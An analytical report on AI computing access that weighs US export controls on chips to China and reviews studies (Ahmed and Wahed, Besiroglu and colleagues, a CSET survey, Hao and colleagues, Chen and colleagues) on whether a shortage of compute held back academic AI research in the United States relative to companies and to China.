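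Access has probably improved since then. Shenzhen introduced vouchers worth 500 million yuan (about $68 million) a year, which pay up to half the cost when companies, universities and research institutes rent computing to train models (South China Morning Post's *Chinese cities offer subsidies to boost access to the computing power*). One year of vouchers is worth roughly half of what NSF's two awards of 2026 will provide over several years. In December 2025 Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei opened a 633-petaflop/s machine on campus, according to Pandaily's *Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei Unveil "Zhiyuan-1"* (2025). It is more than half as fast as Cloud Brain II and belongs to a single university. Pengcheng Laboratory also planned Cloud Brain III, with up to 16,000 petaflop/s (Caixin Global's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023)).

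### Could restricting China's chips protect an American research lead?

The United States could use computing power to stay ahead either by giving its own researchers more, as Stanford proposed, or by limiting what Chinese researchers could get. It has done much more of the second.

Chinese developers provide the best evidence that restrictions work. At a summit in Beijing, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing as Chinese ones. He argued that this let the Americans train more experimental models and do long-term research, while Chinese companies had to use what they had on current projects (eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*). He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent (The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry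 admits US remains ahead for now*). Replacing American chips is also slow and expensive. CAICT has advised Chinese data centres to stay with Nvidia because moving a model to Chinese chips takes complex engineering (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese think tank advises data centers to stick with Nvidia AI GPUs*).

Export controls explain only part of the gap in computing power. American companies also spent far more on data centres and would probably have pulled ahead anyway. Some Chinese executives have an interest in stressing the shortage, since it helps them argue for subsidies or looser controls.

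Critics of the restrictions argue that they give China a reason to develop its own industry. MERICS found that American policy had turned self-reliance from an old ambition into a necessity. Public centres that had to buy Chinese chips became customers Huawei might not otherwise have won. The critics' concern is that the United States will slow China for some years and then face a rival it can no longer restrict. Supporters can answer that China wanted its own chips long before 2019, as its 2017 plan shows, and that a delay of several years is valuable when AI is improving so quickly. Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's chips in 2026, so the evidence so far favours the supporters on timing, but it doesn't show what will happen once Huawei's chips are good enough.

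The case is weaker for academic research. Most academic projects need tens or hundreds of chips, and Chinese universities could get that many even under export controls. The restrictions most affect the largest training runs, which few academics in either country can attempt. They also don't help American professors who lack computing time, because the chips Nvidia cannot sell in China will probably go to American companies instead.

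Restrictions can also harm American research directly. Many of America's most-cited AI papers are joint work with Chinese institutions, and listing universities makes it riskier to share equipment or technology with them. Giving American academics more computing would not cause this harm.

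## Did a shortage of computing hold academic researchers back?

A lack of computing power helped keep most academics out of research on the largest AI models, but it probably was not the main limit on most academic AI research. After 2012, large technology companies and the top universities published more and more AI papers, while lower-ranked universities fell behind. But in a 2022 CSET survey, American AI researchers reported that a lack of data or people had stopped their projects more often than a lack of computing power had.

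### Who gained from the rise of deep learning?

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) named the gap between large companies and most universities the "compute divide". The study appeared in October 2020, during the debate about a National Research Cloud. It covers 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, such as NeurIPS, and 47 dealt with other subjects, such as software engineering and mobile networks.

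Ahmed and Wahed looked for a change after 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and convinced researchers that neural networks trained on GPUs could beat older methods. Few people had expected this, so universities and companies had not prepared for it. To estimate what would have happened without it, Ahmed and Wahed worked as follows:

1. They sorted institutions into groups, such as the world's top 50 universities, and counted each group's papers at every conference in every year.
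2. They used the non-AI conferences to build a model that closely matched each group's count at the AI conferences before 2012.
3. They used the model to predict the group's count from 2012 onwards, and subtracted the prediction from the real number.

If a group published 100 papers at an AI conference and the model predicted 60, the estimated effect of deep learning would be 40 papers. The table shows the average effect per AI conference per year, using full counting and fractional counting, in which the groups share the credit for a joint paper.

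| Group | Full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

(One sentence of the paper gives a loss of 8 papers for universities ranked 201 to 300, but the introduction and the results table both have 14.)

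The lower-ranked universities published fewer AI papers than the model predicted, but not necessarily fewer than before, because the conferences were growing quickly. For universities ranked 301 to 500, the shortfall was a quarter of the 22 papers they published at an average conference.

Companies gained mainly by working with leading universities. They published about 41 more papers per conference each year with university partners and 8 more on their own. Of these joint papers, 26 involved a top-50 university and 4 involved one ranked between 301 and 500. This is why the top 50 universities' gain falls by more than half when credit for joint papers is split between the partners.

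Several checks support these results. Ahmed and Wahed applied the same method to two software engineering conferences and found no effect on the large technology companies. They also reran the analysis as if the change had come in 2009 and found no effect before 2012. Because success in AI might have raised a university's rank, they repeated the analysis with rankings from 2011 and got similar results. When they used US News rankings instead, the gain of the top 50 universities shrank to 19 papers, but universities ranked 201 to 300 still lost about 15.

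### Was computing power the reason?

The study is good evidence that AI research became more concentrated after 2012 in a way that the rest of computer science did not. It is weaker evidence that computing power was the cause, because deep learning made GPUs, large datasets and specialist scientists more valuable at the same time, and large companies had more of all three. By one count that Ahmed and Wahed cite, large companies hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. A university that lost its AI professors would probably publish less AI research even if it had plenty of GPUs.

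Ahmed and Wahed tried to isolate the role of computing power by testing whether each group's output followed OpenAI's estimates of the compute used by leading AI systems. As the estimates rose, companies published much more, the top 50 universities published slightly more, and universities ranked below 100 published less. But each year's estimate is the same for every institution, so it doesn't show which universities had GPUs. Anything else that grew over the same period, such as salaries for AI scientists, could produce the same pattern.

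The computing estimates are also doubtful. For 2019, Ahmed and Wahed used 186,000 petaflop/s-days, a figure extrapolated from OpenAI's trend. This is about 50 times the computing used to train GPT-3 a year later, and it makes up 85 percent of the total for all 20 years. The test therefore mostly compares 2019 with earlier years.

They also compared the words different groups used in abstracts at AAAI, a large AI conference, between 2012 and 2018. Large technology companies and top-50 universities mentioned GPUs more often than universities ranked 301 to 500 did. The lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods that need less computing, such as support vector machines, and about the cost of computation. A shortage of computing power could explain this, but so could a shortage of people trained in deep learning.

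A better test would compare universities that had acquired a large machine with similar ones that had not. Ahmed and Wahed had no data on each university's hardware, but they still concluded that governments might have to provide a national research cloud. A cloud would help the lower-ranked universities only if computing power was what they lacked, or if it came with money for staff.

### Did academics stop building large models?

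By the early 2020s, academics working without companies built few of the models that used the most computing power. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable AI models and identified those whose training compute was in the top quarter for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65 percent of these models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Company teams working alone built about 81 percent in 2022.

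The gap was widest for language models and image generators. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that came out in 2022, companies alone built 16 and academic institutions alone built one. The largest such model from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which works with proteins. Its developers used supercomputers at Oak Ridge, the home of Summit, but training it took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the largest company model.

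The academic share could have fallen even if academics built as many large models as before, since companies may have built many more. But Besiroglu and colleagues also found that in papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with a company author reported hardware that was on average five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30 percent of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics.

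Academics also became less prominent in topics that needed more computing. In 1.2 million papers on 25 topics in machine learning, Besiroglu and colleagues counted words that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU" and "large-scale". Between 2012 and 2021, a 10 percent rise in these words was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. For language modelling, the fall was 2.8 percent. The measure is rough because the list includes ordinary words such as "size", "memory" and "days", but other lists gave similar results.

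Money was only part of the problem. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large training runs need engineers who can keep many chips working together, and that university research groups rarely employ them. Academics also have wider interests than companies, and many of their questions do not need much computing power, so some of the decline in their work on compute-heavy topics may have been by choice.

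Many academics adapted by studying models that companies had released for free. After Google published its language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers about BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Academics could work on large models without paying to train them, but they depended on companies to keep releasing new ones. Companies were also less open than academics about their own research. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, about 81 percent of those by purely academic teams released their code, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the rate was about 32 percentage points lower for all-company teams.

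### What did researchers say limited their work?

CSET surveyed American researchers in June and July 2022 and published the results in a 2023 report. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the method more fully. The report mentions more than 400 researchers and the paper more than 500, probably because the paper adds 123 people who answered only some of the questions to the 410 who finished.

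For its survey, CSET found 27,172 people with an American affiliation who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. It added 3,894 people in industry, found through LinkedIn, because companies publish less. Of those who finished the survey, 67 percent worked in universities, 29 percent in companies and 3 percent in government.

Gelles and colleagues do not give a response rate. If CSET wrote to everyone on its lists, the 533 responses amount to 1.7 percent. With a rate that low, respondents may differ from those who did not reply. Researchers with strong complaints about computing might have been more likely to respond, or those with no interest in it less likely. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, which holds the survey's materials, reports that including another 47 responses, collected through personal networks, would not have changed the main results.

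The table compares the answers about people, data and computing power. The last two rows are about progress in AI as a whole, where "people" means more researchers in the field.

| Answer | People | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 51% | 52% |
| First thing they would buy if their budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
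| Strongly agree that it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 47% | 59% |
| Strongly agree that it will drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 44% | 40% |

When asked how they would spend a larger budget, about half the researchers said they would first hire someone, and only a fifth said they would buy computing. This question is the most useful one here because a resource can be important without being scarce. Nearly every project needs skilled people, for example, even if it already has enough of them.

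Still, 76 percent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they lacked computing power. But 43 percent had never rejected a project for that reason, and researchers rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or staff. When computing power was short, many apparently ran a smaller experiment instead.

Academics and company researchers gave similar answers. Academics had spent less on computing for their largest project, but the two groups reported using about the same number of GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran). This measure probably hides part of the gap, because an hour on an old desktop chip counts as much as an hour on the newest data-centre chip. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried about the next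 ten years.

The heaviest users of computing worried most about not having enough, and the academics among them worried more than anyone else. These academics were also more likely to consider computing an important reason to leave a university, though most academics did not. Crumpler's fear that a shortage would drive researchers into companies was therefore reasonable for the small group who trained large models, but the survey does not support it for academics in general.

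When CSET asked what the government should provide, allowing more than one answer, 325 people chose grants, 268 chose computing power, 238 chose data and 148 chose technical staff. Some doubted that a government machine would stay up to date, and one would rather see taxes invested in people, whose careers last for decades, than in hardware that lasts a few years.

### Why do the studies seem to disagree?

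The studies seem to disagree mainly because they cover different researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at the largest models, which very few people build, while CSET surveyed researchers across the field, including robotics and computer vision. A shortage of computing can keep nearly all academics from training large language models, while a typical researcher, whose experiments run on a few chips, is still held back more by hiring.

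Researchers also choose subjects that suit their equipment. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita explained that academics without much computing had already chosen work that did not need it, and so worried less than policymakers expected. One respondent to the survey described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Such a researcher would report no shortage, even if a larger machine would have led to different and perhaps better research. The survey therefore measures how much researchers wanted more computing for the work they had chosen, and may miss much of the research they never considered.

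Another problem is that nearly all the academics on CSET's list had recently published in a leading journal or at a leading conference. If a lack of computing had kept someone out of those conferences, as Ahmed and Wahed believe happened at lower-ranked universities, that person was less likely to receive the survey. CSET found email addresses from universities of every rank, but the published figures cover everyone it contacted, so they don't show how many people at lower-ranked universities answered.

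A university with little money can afford neither people nor computing, and one with more money has to decide which to pay for first. The popularity of grants in the survey, and the $185 million of highly rated AI proposals that NSF left unfunded in 2018, suggest that many academics were short of money in general. Public computers would have helped them, but most would probably have preferred money.

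Gelles and colleagues warn that free computing could widen the gap among academics, because the people who already use a lot of it are the most eager to get more and know how to use it. The national machines that existed before NAIRR provide some evidence for this. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the most research-intensive American universities (R1 universities) had 71 percent of the users between 2014 and 2023 and about three-quarters of the computing time. These universities also employ a large share of the country's researchers, so the figures do not prove that the allocation was unfair. They suggest, however, that public computing will not automatically reach the universities that fell behind.

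### Did the shortage get worse after ChatGPT?

CSET finished its survey a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Large language models were then a minority interest. Micah Musser, the lead author of CSET's report, argued in The Hill in 2023 that policy should suit the whole AI field, not just "a few important but anomalous language models". CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* also said that the computing needs of the largest models were growing more slowly.

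Research on large models soon became common. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers about foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, rose from 2 percent of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024. Computing needs also kept growing, according to Epoch AI's figures. CSET's results may therefore understate how many academics now need large amounts of computing.

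Later surveys found that most academics had only a few chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), based on a three-week survey of academics in April 2024, reports that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and that very few rented computing from cloud companies. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so it may not represent academics as a whole. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on an NSF workshop, describes typical campus machines with a few hundred data-centre GPUs shared among many groups.

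Academics wrote most of the papers on foundation models. Hao and colleagues attribute 4,851 papers to academic institutions and 1,425 to companies, based on the senior author's affiliation. The median paper used four GPUs. Only 13 percent dealt with training a model from scratch, which takes by far the most chips. The others mostly adapted existing models or studied how they behave.

The published figures probably understate how much computing a project needs. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors and could compare their answers with the published papers in 140 cases. In 46 percent of these, the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments they left out. Companies and universities used similar numbers of GPUs, but companies dominated at the highest computing speeds.

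*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what academics gain from better hardware. The study examined 13,921 papers from three leading language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, but its results cover only the approximately 39 percent that gave both the type and the number of GPUs.

The hardware in the median paper became almost 14 times as fast in five years, reaching 1,248 trillion operations per second in 2025, the peak speed of four Nvidia A100s. Running at 30 percent of that speed, this hardware could repeat AlexNet's training in about 22 minutes but would need nearly 27 years to repeat GPT-3's. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grew fivefold a year, which comes to about 3,000-fold over the same five years. Academics and others who publish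 at these conferences have far better equipment than in 2020 but are much further behind the largest projects.

Papers with more computing power were only slightly more influential. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing speed had 84 to 90 percent of the total, but received only 27 to 32 percent of the citations and 20 to 33 percent of the awards. When Chen and colleagues compared papers on the same topic from the same year, those with ten times as much computing speed ranked about 3.5 places out of 100 higher in citations. Better-known authors or richer institutions may explain part of this difference.

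These results are evidence against the idea that any academic with more chips will do more important work. But they are weak evidence about what researchers lose when they can't enter a topic at all, because a researcher who avoids large models for lack of GPUs is compared with others working on a topic that needs less computing. The same problem affects Hao and colleagues' finding that accepted and rejected papers at one conference, ICLR, used very similar hardware. That comparison leaves out projects that researchers never started.

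### Did the shortage hurt the United States more than China?

These studies mostly compared companies with universities, or well-equipped researchers with others. None measured whether a shortage of computing reduced the American lead over China. Ahmed and Wahed used worldwide university rankings, so the groups that fell behind could include Chinese universities as well as American ones. The companies they studied included the Chinese firms Tencent, Baidu and SenseTime. CSET surveyed only people in the United States. If universities everywhere were short of computing, the shortage alone would not have changed which country led.

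A shortage of computing could have changed the balance between the two countries if it had left American academics worse off than Chinese ones. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that the gap between companies and other researchers may be smaller in China, because Chinese research organisations, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, built a notable share of the large models developed outside industry. This fits the argument of 2020 better than anything in the American studies, but it concerns a few favoured institutions rather than ordinary Chinese professors.

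Chen and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison of countries. Among language papers with a Chinese institution, 30.4 percent were in the best-equipped fifth for their year, the highest share of any country. American papers were also overrepresented in that group, but by less. The comparison includes company papers, counts joint work for both countries, pools 2020 to 2025 and leaves out work that American companies did not publish. It therefore can't show that Chinese academics had more computing than American academics in 2020. It does suggest that Chinese researchers in this field were not short of hardware by international standards.

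Nobody appears to have estimated how much research academics in the United States or China gave up for lack of computing. A study would need both estimates to show that the shortage weakened the American position.
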